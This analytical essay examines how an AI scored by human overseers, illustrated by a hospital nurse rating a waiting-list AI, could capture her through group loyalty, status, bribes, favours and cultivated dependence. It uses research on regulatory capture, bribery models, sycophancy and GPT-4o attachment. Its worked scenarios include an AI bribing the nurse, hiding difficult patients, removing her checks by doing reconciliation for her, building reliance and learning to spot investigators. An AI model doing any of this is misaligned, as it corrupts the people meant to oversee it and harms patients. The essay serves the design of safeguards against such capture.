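Part of his answer is cultural capture, in which an industry influences officials through shared, mostly unspoken ways of seeing the world. Officials are more likely to adopt a position if it comes from people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status, or people in their social circle.

Group identity can override an official's formal role. In 2010, staff from a new consumer protection agency visited a large financial institution, where an executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. The person, who worked for the institution's regulator, replied, "No, I'm one of you." Psychologists can produce such loyalties by sorting people into arbitrary groups. In one experiment, people gave more money to members of their own group and were more likely to reward them and less likely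 to punish them. An AI can share the nurse's daily tasks, talk about "our" waiting list and take her side against the managers. But she did not go to college with it, and she cannot imagine being an AI in five years' time, as a regulator can imagine working for a bank. That people would extend group loyalty to an AI without those ties is a guess from experiments on humans.

An AI can probably make more use of status. Banks had wealth, glamour and the support of famous economists. Regulators who could not follow the mathematics of new risk models had to choose between an old rule that everyone knew was wrong and a new theory that drew on Nobel-winning work. People who are respected in one subject also gain influence in others. Kwak cites a society in which people listened more to great turtle hunters, even on public affairs. An AI has no wealth or social position to admire, but it can be visibly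 better than the nurse at much of her own work. If it is right about operating theatres every week, she may start deferring to it about what makes a waiting list fair, or about what she owes it.

Social ties work even on officials who want nothing from industry. Kwak quotes a blogger who left a meeting at the US Treasury feeling grateful and more sympathetic, and concluded that he had been "corrupted, a little", though the only material benefit was cookies. An AI can't get to know the nurse through their children's school, but it can be as persistent as the banks. In early 2011 the head of the American derivatives regulator estimated that large institutions or corporations accounted for more than 90% of the 475 meetings in the previous five months. Consumer groups could not attend meetings that often, but an AI can be there whenever the nurse opens her computer. She may also find it hard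 to end a conversation with it. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports research in which many companion apps answered users' goodbyes with emotional manipulation, which sometimes increased users' activity after the goodbye up to 14-fold.

Kwak thinks this sort of capture can be harder to undo than bribery. A bribed official would switch sides for a better offer, but an official who has absorbed the industry's outlook has trouble seeing where it came from, so neither money nor argument easily changes that outlook.

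Kwak's theory is hard to test. Officials always have other reasons for their decisions, and deregulatory presidents also appointed people who had agreed with the banks long before they reached Washington. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), Kwak concedes that it is hard to prove that cultural capture happens. A hospital could run a better test by picking some nurses at random to talk with the AI, showing the others only its reports, and comparing the scores the two groups gave.

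### People who took up an AI's cause

Some people have already become advocates for an AI after talking to it at length. *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes Reddit users who believed they had "awakened" a persona in a chatbot, most often GPT-4o, and who began posting on its behalf. Their posts about earlier interests gave way to manifestos about the persona's consciousness, which the AI had largely written. The essay reports 115 cases, with a guess of 2,000 to 10,000 in all, and almost none from before January 2025. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* gives this account in much the same words, so it should not count as a second investigation.

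A sequel, *How AI Manipulates*, follows one user through the only transcript its author could find that seemed to show such a case from the beginning. The chatbot made vague guesses about the user's character, as a fortune-teller might, and led him through imagined scenes from his childhood. It suggested he vow never to abandon the "lost" part of himself it had described, then encouraged him to become someone who acts in the world. He later published code and a video demonstration to spread the persona, and started a fundraiser that raised nothing. In 35 of the 115 cases, the user was running a project, usually an online community, a website, or code and manifestos posted online.

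These cases suggest that people can sincerely take up an AI's cause, but they are weak evidence that the AI set out to recruit them. The conversation in the transcript began with a prompt that seems to have come from an online community devoted to a mystical chatbot. Several readers thought the chatbot was playing a role that the user had asked for and then took too seriously. The author admits that people with projects to promote were easier to find. Without a comparison group, we also can't rule out that some of these users would have taken up another cause without a chatbot.

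Even 10,000 people would be only one in 50,000 of the 500 million who used ChatGPT each week in April 2025. If issuers were affected at that rate, a hospital would have little to worry about. But an AI might target the issuers who are easiest to sway, since chatbots trained on users' ratings learned to pick out the 2% who could be gamed. Unlike issuers, the Reddit users also had no principal to betray. One reader of the first essay, who supports rights for AIs, objected that adults are free to speak up for a chatbot. A nurse is free to do so too, except when she is scoring the AI on behalf of her patients.

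The author later noticed that many of the users had stopped posting this sort of material a month or two earlier, and credited this partly to OpenAI making GPT-4o harder to access. If that is right, the users' conviction depended partly on continued contact with the model.

### How well the defences work

Warning labels do not look promising. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. An issuer already knows she is dealing with an AI, so she would learn nothing new from a label.

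The coaching experiment trained people to persuade, so it helps show whether a human colleague could argue effectively against the AI, but not whether training would help a listener resist it. After two four-hour sessions studying the AI that had beaten them, the debaters made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily have been chance. A colleague with less talent and time than the debaters would start well behind the AI. A second AI could keep up, but whoever built it would influence what the issuer heard.

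Each participant in those experiments heard only one side, so the results do not show how persuasive the arguments would be after a good reply. Kwak suggests that agencies should employ independent devil's advocates, who would force officials to justify their positions. He cites an experiment in which people playing plaintiffs and defendants had to list the weaknesses in their own cases. This removed their bias towards their own side and made it easier to settle.

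Hearing the other side may help much less than having to work it out oneself. In 2005 the economist Raghuram Rajan told the Federal Reserve's main policy conference that financial liberalisation was making the global financial system less stable. A vice chair of the Federal Reserve and a former Treasury secretary strongly criticised him, and the Federal Reserve did not change its policy. The officials could dismiss the weaknesses Rajan pointed out, whereas the people in the experiment had to find the weaknesses themselves. A hospital could copy the experiment by asking the nurse to write down the best reason for withholding the score each time before she decides whether to grant it.

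Limiting the AI to human length and speed cut its persuasive effect by 4.2 points, or about 30%, but it was still as persuasive as a coached debater. A hospital could go further and make the AI submit its figures on a fixed form, with no room to discuss its own character or what it deserves. The nurse would then lose the chance to question it. She would also still form an opinion of the AI from its work, so one that was usually right could gain status with her without arguing for itself.

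## How bribery captures an issuer and what it costs

A bribed nurse grants the AI its score because she gets something in return and, unlike a persuaded nurse, may not believe the AI deserves it. Economists have studied bribery since at least the 1970s, mostly of inspectors, regulators and police officers, and their models give a rough way to calculate when a bribe will work.

### When a bribe can succeed

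Suppose a reward is worth V to the AI, so V is the most the AI would spend to get it. Each unit the AI spends on a bribe is worth k units to the issuer. If she takes the bribe, she has a probability p of being caught, in which case she loses L. A bribe can succeed when kV is greater than pL, because there is then a bribe that the AI would offer and the issuer would accept.

Take V = 10,000, k = 0.5, p = 0.1 and L = 40,000. The AI can offer the nurse at most 5,000 in value, and her expected loss is 4,000, so the bribe can succeed. The AI must spend at least 8,000 to make up for that loss. If the hospital raises the chance of catching her to 0.15, her expected loss rises to 6,000 and the bribe fails. It also fails if the reward is worth half as much to the AI, because the AI can then offer at most 2,500. A conscience has the same effect as a penalty. If taking any bribe would trouble the nurse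 as much as losing 1,500, she needs at least 5,500 to accept, which is more than the AI can offer.

The hospital can choose L. *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and the Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974) proposed paying enforcers more and monitoring them, so that honesty is worth more to them than a bribe. If the nurse earns 4,000 a year more than she could elsewhere and has ten years left to work, she has about 40,000 to lose. With two years left she has only 8,000, and an offer worth a little over 800 would be enough. A pension she forfeits if caught would keep L high towards the end of her career.

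Economists call a contract collusion-proof if no hidden deal would benefit both the supervisor and the person supervised. In the example, the hospital needs L to be at least 50,000, so it must pay the nurse a premium of 5,000 a year for ten years, whether or not the AI ever offers her anything.

Paying the nurse a bounty for reporting an offer looks much cheaper, because the payment only has to cover the gap between the best bribe and her expected loss, which is 1,000. But a bounty gives her a reason to invent or provoke offers. She could also demand favours from an innocent AI by threatening to report it. The AI's logs would help settle such disputes, as long as the AI cannot alter them.

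### Why a flat salary does not keep an issuer honest

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) shows why a hospital can't avoid all this by paying the nurse the same whatever score she gives. In one of its examples, a worker makes parts, and an engineer inspects a sample for faults and reports to the owner, who cannot judge quality directly. If the owner can see every payment, a flat salary for the engineer works. The engineer gains nothing by lying, so the owner can safely cut the worker's pay when the engineer reports faults.

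If the worker can secretly reward the engineer, the same arrangement stops working. Every fault the engineer hides saves the worker money, and the two can share the saving. The engineer's reports then contain no information, and the owner would do better not to employ an engineer. Tirole thought these hidden rewards would usually be something other than money. He cited the sociologist Michel Crozier, whose studies of two French state organisations found that foremen mostly sided with their workers and gave managers little reliable information about their workshops.

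The engineer becomes useful again if the owner can observe something else that depends on quality and tie the engineer's pay to it. The hospital could tie part of the nurse's pay to how patients fare a year later, including those who disappeared from the list. She would then share some of their loss, but she would also bear the risk of bad luck unrelated to her decisions, and would probably want more pay in return.

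The hospital can also reduce what the AI stands to gain. In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, Laffont and Tirole (1991) concluded that an organisation threatened by capture should reduce the stakes that interest groups have in its decisions. In their model of a regulated firm, this means giving the firm weaker financial incentives, and the public loses some efficiency as a result. A smaller bonus for short waiting lists would give the AI less reason to bribe the nurse, but also less reason to shorten the lists.

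Laffont and Tirole also found that a group has more power when it benefits from poorly informed regulation. *The politics of government decision-making*, in a longer summary, rejects the idea that influence goes to whoever would pay most. An AI that is hiding patients benefits from poor information and needs the nurse only to keep quiet, whereas a patients' group that wanted the truth to come out would need her to act.

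### What changes when the briber is an AI

When a company bribes an official, k is usually below 1, because hiding the payment costs money and a favour is often worth less to the official than its price. An AI can do better. For a small amount of computing it could plan the nurse's rota, write her job applications and tutor her son, which might save her hundreds of pounds. With V still at 10,000 and L at 40,000, the chance of detection needed to stop a bribe rises quickly with k:

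| Value to the issuer of each unit the AI spends (k) | Most the AI can offer her (kV) | Chance of detection needed to stop the bribe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5,000 | 12.5% |
| 1 | 10,000 | 25% |
| 2 | 20,000 | 50% |
| 5 | 50,000 | No chance is high enough |

In the table, every unit the AI spends is worth as much to the nurse as the first, but her son needs only so much tutoring. If the AI's services were worth at most 3,000 to her in total, they would not cover her expected loss of 4,000, however little the AI spent on them. An AI that can offer only clerical help may therefore be less dangerous than it appears from the table, and one that can send money or find her a better job may be more dangerous.

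The AI might also bribe the nurse with something that belongs to the principal, for example by moving her mother to the top of the waiting list. The AI gives up nothing, the nurse may gain a great deal, and another patient waits longer. No realistic salary premium would reliably outweigh such a favour. The hospital would do better to make sure that the AI controls nothing the nurse or her family wants, which is one purpose of rules on independence.

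An AI's promise of a bribe is harder to trust than a company's. A court would not enforce either promise, but a company will probably still exist next year, and an official can find out whether it has rewarded people like her before. The hospital may retrain or replace the AI next month, and its successor may have no record of the deal or no reason to honor it. If the nurse puts the probability that the AI will deliver at t, the bribe can succeed only if tkV is greater than pL. In the original example, she must be more than 80% confident. At 50%, the AI's offer is worth 2,500 to her, so she refuses.

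The AI can avoid the problem by tutoring the nurse first. It then has to trust her, because she could accept the tutoring and still withhold the score. But if they deal every month, neither has to trust the other for long. The AI helps her in March, she grants the score at the end of March, and either can stop in April. Tirole argued that long relationships help people enforce hidden deals, and gave this as a reason organisations use outside consultants and move civil servants between posts. Repeated deals also turn a bribe into capture, because a nurse who expects help next month has a continuing reason to serve the AI.

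### Bribes that nobody has to mention

The model describes a bargain, but the AI and the nurse may never discuss one. She might simply feel that she owes it something. *You Owe Me* (Malmendier and Schmidt, 2017) reports an experiment in which participants chose between two products for somebody else, and some had first received a small gift from one of the producers. The participants were 740 undergraduates in Munich, and another student played the "client" who would bear the consequences, according to the American Economic Association. The gift carried no information about the products, and participants could expect no further gifts. It still strongly influenced their choices in the producer's favor, even though they understood why the producer had given it.

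Participants responded more strongly to a gift when doing so came at the client's expense than in an ordinary exchange of gifts between two people. In the 2012 version of the paper, Malmendier and Schmidt also reported that people reacted strongly against a producer who could have given a gift and didn't. Disclosing gifts or limiting their size did not reduce their effect. Paying participants to choose well helped, but withholding such payments when they were possible backfired.

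The design rules out information and future rewards as explanations. The main remaining doubt is whether the result holds outside the laboratory. The students had no professional duty to the client and no career to lose, and some may have taken the gift as a hint about what the experimenters wanted. They were also responding to another person, and nobody knows whether people feel the same obligation to an AI that does them a favour. If they do, an AI that does the nurse a favour first can rely less on the nurse weighing up what there is to gain.

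Doctors do have a professional duty, and drug companies buy them meals. *Pharmaceutical industry-sponsored meals and physician prescribing patterns for medicare beneficiaries* (DeJong, Aguilar, Tseng and colleagues, 2016) compared American doctors' prescriptions with records of industry payments. The study covered 279,669 physicians and 63,524 payments linked to four brand-name drugs, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Pharmaceutical company-sponsored meals associated with higher prescription rates*. Doctors who had received a single meal promoting one of the drugs were more likely to prescribe it instead of its rivals. The odds were 18% higher for a cholesterol drug, 52% and 70% higher for two blood-pressure drugs, and 118% higher for an antidepressant, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Doctors who accept industry lunches prescribe more promoted drugs*. If a doctor would otherwise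 have chosen the antidepressant for 5% of the relevant patients, a 118% increase in the odds would raise that to about 10%.

More meals, and meals that cost over $20, were associated with still more prescribing, but DeJong and colleagues warn that they did not establish a cause. Companies may invite the doctors who already like their drugs, and would have reason to invite the keenest most often and feed them best. That could produce the whole pattern without any doctor changing a prescription. Supporters also say the meals help doctors learn about new treatments, in which case some of the extra prescriptions might have been good ones.

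### Patent examiners and their future employers

A study of American patent examiners addresses causation better. Examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office decide whether to grant patents, and many leave after a few years to work for law firms that file applications. An examiner with two years' experience earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a patent attorney can start at up to $160,000. The cover page of each letter from the office names both the examiner and the firm, so each knows who the other is. Supervisors must review every decision, but in practice they mostly approve them.

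*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked more than a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired those examiners. Examiners granted 12.6–17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them. Other inventors cited those patents 21–27% less often, which suggests that the examiners had let weaker applications through.

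The obvious alternative is that the hiring did not influence the decisions. An examiner might have preferred a firm's work for reasons of her own, and the firm might then have hired her because they got on. Tabakovic and Wollmann tested this in several ways:

- **Assignment:** the office allocates applications within each technical unit more or less at random, so examiners could not simply pick easy cases from firms they liked.
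- **Neighbouring firms:** examiners also granted 6.2–11% more patents to other firms in the same ZIP code as their future employer. They may have hoped to work in that area without knowing who would have a vacancy.
- **Timing:** the effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring examiners, and there is no obvious reason why an examiner's private tastes should follow the job market.
- **Universities:** examiners who later left were more generous to firms near the university they had attended, which they had chosen before they decided any applications. Those who stayed at the office showed no such pattern.

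Together these tests make it hard to explain the whole effect by private preference, but they do not show that anyone made a deal. Tabakovic and Wollmann point out that a tacit understanding, or just a social norm, would leave the same pattern in the data. An examiner could favor a firm merely because she suspects it will remember how she treated it.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) notes that conclusions about officials who move into industry vary by agency. Among the studies that Tabakovic and Wollmann cite, those on bank examiners tended to find no sign of capture, and one study found that law firms defending companies against the US securities regulator hired its harsher prosecutors. Those firms wanted skill, and a tough record was evidence of it. An AI that promises an issuer future favours gains little from her toughness unless she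 can direct it at somebody else, so in that respect it resembles the firms in the patent study more than the law firms.

A favour can also persuade a supervisor not to check. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes between paying a supervisor to misreport her findings and paying her beforehand to stop looking. In the paper's model, the principal can ignore advance payments when supervision is likely to produce information at low cost. The hospital AI might offer to reconcile the patient records that the nurse would otherwise check by hand. That saves her a day's work and removes a check that might have caught the AI. Because she never finds the missing patients, she doesn't have to lie about them, and she could honestly describe the reconciliation as a helpful feature of the software.

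### Little direct evidence about AIs

As of October 2026, there appears to be no well-documented case of an AI agent paying a person, or doing them a favour, to obtain a reward that the person controlled. The experiments that trained chatbots on users' ratings tested what the chatbots said, and the persuasion experiments tested arguments. The gift, meal and patent studies are all about people influencing other people. They support the claim that issuers can be bought cheaply and without an explicit bargain, but they cannot show that AIs will try to buy them.

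Training on approval could also produce such favours without the AI planning them, if issuers are more likely to approve work after the AI has helped them with something else. A developer could easily mistake these favours for good service. They might be good service if the issuer is also the customer, but they create a conflict of interest if she is acting for patients.

Researchers could test part of this by repeating Malmendier and Schmidt's experiment with an AI as the giver. The AI would help some participants, chosen at random, with a personal chore before all of them score its work on behalf of a third person. If the participants it helped gave higher scores for work of the same quality, that would show that people return an AI's favors even when doing so harms the person they are scoring for.

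### Hiding what each issuer has to lose

If a hospital pays every nurse the same salary premium, an AI can work out exactly how large a bribe it must offer. *Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang, 2017) proposes varying what supervisors have to lose and hiding it from the people they supervise, so that anyone who wants to bribe a supervisor has to guess how much to offer.

Suppose the AI gains 4,000 by dropping difficult patients and loses 10,000 if the nurse withholds the score. For simplicity, let k be 1 and leave the chance of detection at 0.1. If every nurse has 40,000 to lose, the cheapest bribe costs the AI 4,000. That is its entire gain, so it has no reason to drop the patients.

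Now suppose only 40% of nurses have 40,000 to lose, the other 60% have nothing to lose, and the AI can't tell them apart. If it offers 4,000, every nurse accepts, but the bribe again uses up its gain. If it offers almost nothing, 60% accept and 40% refuse and withhold the score, so the AI loses 40% of 10,000, or 4,000, on average. Neither offer makes misbehaviour worthwhile. The average stake per nurse has fallen from 40,000 to 16,000, which cuts the cost of the hospital's premiums by 60%. According to Ortner and Chassang's formula, spreading the stakes more finely between zero and 40,000 brings the average down to about 9,350. In their simple model, the method saves more than half the cost whenever the penalty for misbehaving is at least twice the gain.

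Most of the nurses would take a small bribe and cover for the AI if it misbehaved, so the method works only if the AI responds to the risk of meeting one who refuses. It works better when the AI has more to lose from a refusal. The hospital can still follow the advice to lower the stakes if it reduces what the AI can gain by misbehaving and leaves the penalty large. But once an AI has misbehaved, a large penalty also increases the bribe it would offer to escape.

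Hidden incentives can increase bribery if issuers already differ in how much a bribe would trouble them. Suppose 1% of nurses would overcome their scruples for less than 1,000, 4% for less than 2,000, and 9% for less than 3,000. The AI offers 3,000. If every nurse expects to lose 1,000 by accepting, 4% accept. If half expect to lose 2,000 and half expect to lose nothing, 1% of the first group and 9% of the second accept, so varying the stakes raises the overall share to 5%. Ortner and Chassang find that equal stakes are best when this share rises faster and faster with the size of the bribe over the whole range, as it does in this example. They also find that some variation helps whenever the best bribe under equal stakes costs the briber no more than half the penalty it avoids.

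A hospital can't easily observe its nurses' scruples, and the number of problems they report is ambiguous. Reports may rise because there is more misbehaviour or because fewer nurses are hiding it. Ortner and Chassang mention a study of India in which having more women in local government increased reports of crimes against women but reduced the crimes themselves. They propose comparing supervisors who already have different amounts at stake. If those with the most and least to lose together report more problems, on average, than those in the middle, varying the stakes slightly more should reduce misbehaviour. This requires many supervisors, so it would suit an AI company with thousands of raters better than a hospital with a few nurses.

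Secrecy is the harder requirement. The model assumes that supervisors cannot prove to a briber what they have to lose. But a nurse could show the AI her contract to justify a higher price, or the AI could read the contract itself if the hospital also uses the AI for payroll. Repeated dealings would also reveal how much she has at stake, since a nurse who accepts a trivial favour probably has little to lose. The hospital would have to keep the contracts out of the AI's reach and redraw each nurse's stake from time to time.

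Developers could place undercover investigators among the people who grant an AI's rewards, with instructions to record every favour it offers. Police in New York City did something similar in an operation known as Ampscam, in which officers posed as inspectors of electrical installations and arrested contractors who tried to bribe them to approve poor work. Developers might learn more from one offer than the police did from one contractor, because other copies of the same AI probably behave in much the same way. But training the AI against the recorded offers could teach it to recognise investigators rather than to stop offering favours, much as the chatbots trained on users' ratings learned to recognise gameable users.

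## How dependence captures an issuer

A nurse who turns down a bribe is no worse off than before the offer. But a nurse who already depends on the AI may lose something she needs if she withholds its score, so the AI doesn't have to offer her anything new. A rule against gifts won't prevent this, because what she could lose may be the ordinary service that the hospital bought the AI to provide.

### What withholding the reward would cost

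Emotional dependence is attachment to the AI itself. A nurse who has talked to it through months of night shifts may worry that a low score will make the hospital replace it, or that retraining will turn it into something she doesn't recognise. If she withholds a high score, she could lose its company, and she might feel that she had betrayed it.

An issuer is practically dependent on the AI when her work or income relies on it. Suppose the AI saves the nurse 30 hours of paperwork a month, and if she withholds a score, there is a 20% chance that her managers will suspend it for three months. Withholding the score then adds an average of 18 hours to her paperwork. A contractor whose only job is to rate one company's AI could lose her whole income if her low ratings led the company to abandon it.

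An issuer depends on the AI for judgement if she can assess its work only with its help. Reading the AI's summary of the waiting list might take the nurse ten minutes, while going through the records herself takes a week. To withhold the score for a good reason, she has to spend that week on the records. If she has forgotten how to check them, or never learned, more time won't help, and she must either trust the AI or accuse it without evidence.

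The hospital can reduce practical dependence by ensuring that a nurse who gives the AI a low score doesn't lose help with her paperwork. It could promise that the AI will keep doing the paperwork whatever score she gives, or move the paperwork to a different system. The promise helps less if she is attached to the AI, since a low score may lead to retraining that changes it, and it doesn't help if she can't tell whether the score should be low.

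### Oberman's model of reliance

Dependence can develop without anyone intending it, but an AI may also have a reason to encourage it. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, works out when it does. In his model, an AI can only give advice, and the person who receives it approves of each message to a greater or lesser degree. Reliance, written e, is the share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice. If e is 0.3, she does what the AI recommends 30% of the time and what she would have done anyway the rest of the time. After each message, reliance changes as follows:

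e(next) = (1 − d)e + h(1 − e)

Here d is the share of existing reliance that fades each round, and h is how strongly the message builds reliance. Because h is multiplied by 1 − e, a message adds less reliance when the person already relies heavily on the AI.

Each round, the AI chooses between the most helpful answer, which builds no reliance, and a slightly less helpful message that does. Choosing the second immediately lowers the AI's approval by c. But each unit of reliance raises its approval in every later round by a, because a person who defers to the AI questions its answers less.

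Whether building reliance benefits the AI depends on its discount factor, which is how much it values approval in the next round compared with the same approval now. Take a = 1, c = 0.1, h = 0.01 and d = 0. With the first reliance-building message, the AI gives up 0.1 now and gains 0.01 in every later round, so it benefits overall if it values all the later rounds together more than ten present ones. This requires a discount factor above 10/11, or about 0.909. Oberman's general formula for the threshold is c / (ah + c(1 − d)). The threshold rises to about 0.917 if people lose 1% of their reliance each round and 0.952 if they lose 5%.

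When no reliance fades, the AI's best plan is to build reliance at the start and then stop. It stops once e reaches 1 − c(1 − g)/(ahg), where g is the discount factor, because so little room is left that another message would no longer repay its cost. The formulas give these results for the same values of a, c, h and d:

| Discount factor | Reliance at which building stops | Reliance-building messages needed, starting from zero |
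|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | Building never starts | 0 |
| 0.92 | 0.13 | 14 |
| 0.95 | 0.47 | 64 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 229 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 459 |

If reliance fades, the AI stops building it at a lower level than the corresponding formula gives. Even if the AI builds it constantly, a person's reliance can't rise from zero past h/(h + d), which is one half if 1% fades each round.

Oberman measures the person's loss by how much she can still guarantee herself, whatever the AI tells her. In his simplest example, a person with a reliance of 0.47 can guarantee only 53% of what she could have secured alone. This holds even if the AI's advice is excellent, because she could not fully resist it if it turned bad.

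A monitor that checks each message for harmful advice may not detect any of this, because a message can build reliance while recommending exactly what the person would have done anyway. Testing her reliance on the day the AI starts work doesn't help either, because the AI's later messages change it. Oberman finds that a firm limit on reliance, imposed from outside, caps how much she can no longer guarantee, though the AI may still gain by building reliance up to the limit. Ending the relationship before the AI can benefit from the reliance it has built removes the incentive entirely. A hospital might approximate a limit by making the nurse reach her own decision on a fixed share of cases before seeing the AI's advice.

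### What the model leaves out

People in the model either follow the advice or ignore it. Oberman leaves out the driver who hears a suggested turn, guesses that there is traffic ahead and chooses a third route. The AI also can't change what people want, so the model excludes much of persuasion. The model gives each person a single level of reliance, whereas a nurse might trust the AI with her rota but not with a diagnosis.

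The model also holds people's unaided ability constant. Oberman notes that real ability declines with disuse, and that a break from the AI would not restore it, even if the break reset a person's reliance. If so, the model understates the damage.

The model's numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured a, c or h for a real AI. The value of c matters most for the systems developers train today. Training that rewards only immediate approval has a discount factor of zero, so in the model it would never teach an AI to build reliance when doing so lowers immediate approval. But if reliance-building messages gain approval immediately, the threshold disappears and even this kind of training can reinforce them.

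### Whether building reliance costs approval

Flattery seems to raise approval and encourage people to come back. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 AI models and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They then ran two experiments. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute in which readers of an online forum had judged them to be in the wrong, and read an AI's reply that either took their side or didn't. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed either to justify or to condemn their behaviour.

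In both experiments, people rated the flattering AI's replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. They also became surer that they had been right and less willing to make amends. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) added a third experiment in the version published in *Science*, for a total of 2,405 participants. People trusted a reply less if they thought an AI had written it, but the reply influenced their view of the dispute just as much.

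These results don't establish that flattery earns more approval than good ordinary advice. Cheng and colleagues instructed the comparison AI in the live conversations to treat users' actions as unjustified and morally unacceptable. They had no neutral condition, partly because people often took neutral replies as agreement. Some of the gap may come from people's dislike of being told off. Participants also reported only what they intended to do after a single session, which is far from showing dependence.

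In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, during one week in December 2025. Claude models rated each relevant conversation for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions, and for how much the user relied on the chatbot, from treating it as one tool among many to being unable to get through the day without it. Conversations with heavier reliance were more likely to have the potential for distortion and to contain signs that it had happened.

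Severe cases were rare. The most common severe problem, in which the chatbot confirmed delusions or made things up, occurred in 0.076% of conversations. Anthropic, where two of the researchers worked, says AI's influence on people's personal lives is helpful in the vast majority of cases. Moderate or severe potential for distortion appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software. A nurse scoring a waiting list may be more like the software users, although deciding what is fair to patients also involves her values.

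In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average. This fits Oberman's assumption that approval rises with reliance, but doesn't show that one causes the other. People who rely on a chatbot may be inclined to approve of it anyway. Some users also sent messages the chatbot had written for them and later regretted it, telling the chatbot things like "it wasn't me". A rating given at the time would not have reflected that regret.

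### Four weeks with a friendly AI

An experiment that followed people over time gives a more complicated picture. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people talked to it once and answered questions a month later. The researchers made five versions of a language model, from cold and formal to very warm, by directly adjusting its internal activity, and randomly assigned each person to one. The warmer versions joked, claimed feelings and experiences, and behaved as if they were building a friendship.

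In the first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Over the same weeks, people became sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness grew faster with the warmer versions. It rose most in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. People who had used the warmer versions also wanted future AI companionship about 6 points more than the others did. In the repeated-exposure group, 23% came to like the AI less but found it increasingly hard to part from. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people given a warmer version instead of a colder one, about one more would show this pattern.

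The warmth that created attachment earned the AI more approval from the first day, so in Oberman's terms c was negative. But the warmer versions' ratings then fell as attachment grew, which goes against his assumption that reliance raises approval. The experiment can't settle whether he is right, because attachment isn't the same as reliance and the participants had no reward to grant or withhold. It does suggest that an overseer who looks only for rising scores could miss capture. An attached nurse, for example, might give the AI mediocre scores for months and still refuse to give the one score that would make the hospital switch it off.

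The hospital could probably avoid much of this by using a formal AI that talks only about the waiting list, which should create less attachment. People rated the colder versions just as helpful as the warmer ones, and found them more engaging as the weeks went on. Whichever version they used, people who discussed emotional topics scored about 9 points higher on reliance than those who discussed politics. Developers may be moving the other way, since Kirk and colleagues found that models released between 2023 and 2025 had become warmer. Attachment was strongest at moderate warmth, not far above the level of a typical 2025 model.

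### The protests over GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some wrote that they had lost a friend or a partner. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT again in February 2026, and users protested again.

These users could switch to a newer model immediately, so those who grieved were missing something particular to GPT-4o. Others had practical complaints, such as that the change came without warning or broke routines they had built around the old model. We can't tell from the protests how many people belonged to each group, and the loudest users may not have been typical.

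Only OpenAI could decide whether GPT-4o stayed. It reversed its decision to withdraw the model, although nobody has shown that its managers were attached to it. Its customers' dependence was enough to make withdrawal difficult. Similarly, a nurse who feels no attachment to the hospital's AI may hesitate to withhold its score if forty colleagues would blame her for losing the AI.

### Prison guards who needed the prisoners

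In *The Society of Captives* (1958), a study of the maximum-security prison in Trenton, New Jersey, the sociologist Gresham Sykes described how guards depended in practice on the prisoners. The guards formally had almost total power, but they had few rewards to offer and few punishments that the prisoners still feared, and they couldn't run a cell block by force all day. Their superiors judged them largely on whether the block ran smoothly, which required the prisoners' cooperation. So guards overlooked minor offences, and prisoners kept order in return.

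Sykes saw other pressures on the guards. They spent their days among the prisoners and sometimes became friendly with them. They let prisoners take over small duties and gradually lost control of those duties. A guard also had to consider that prisoners might one day take him hostage in a riot, and that a reputation for leniency could then save him.

Much of the prisoners' influence came from the way the prison judged its guards. A hospital can create the same problem by judging a nurse on the length of a waiting list that the AI keeps short. If she withholds the AI's score and the hospital suspends it, the list grows and she gets a worse appraisal. The hospital could instead judge her on how often later audits of patient records agree with her scores.

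Prisoners could stop cooperating on purpose, and the guards knew it. The hospital AI can influence the nurse without any such intention, because suspending it leaves her with the same extra work either way. If it deliberately worked more slowly after a low score, that would be closer to a threat, and the hospital could check the AI's records for such slowdowns. Sykes studied one prison through observation and interviews, so he couldn't measure how much of the guards' leniency came from dependence and how much from sympathy or a wish to avoid trouble.

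### Boeing employees who certified Boeing aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relied on Boeing's judgement when it certified the 737 MAX. The FAA has to confirm that a new aircraft meets safety rules, but it has long delegated much of the checking to manufacturers' employees. At Boeing, these employees acted on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid their salaries.

Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019. Investigators traced both crashes partly to MCAS, flight-control software that could repeatedly push the nose down if a single sensor gave a faulty reading. An international panel convened by the FAA concluded in 2019 that the agency knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently.

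Doing without Boeing's help would have been very expensive for the FAA. After the second crash, the agency's acting head told the Senate that it would need thousands more employees to do all the certification work itself. It would also have needed engineers who understood the aircraft as well as Boeing's engineers, who knew it best.

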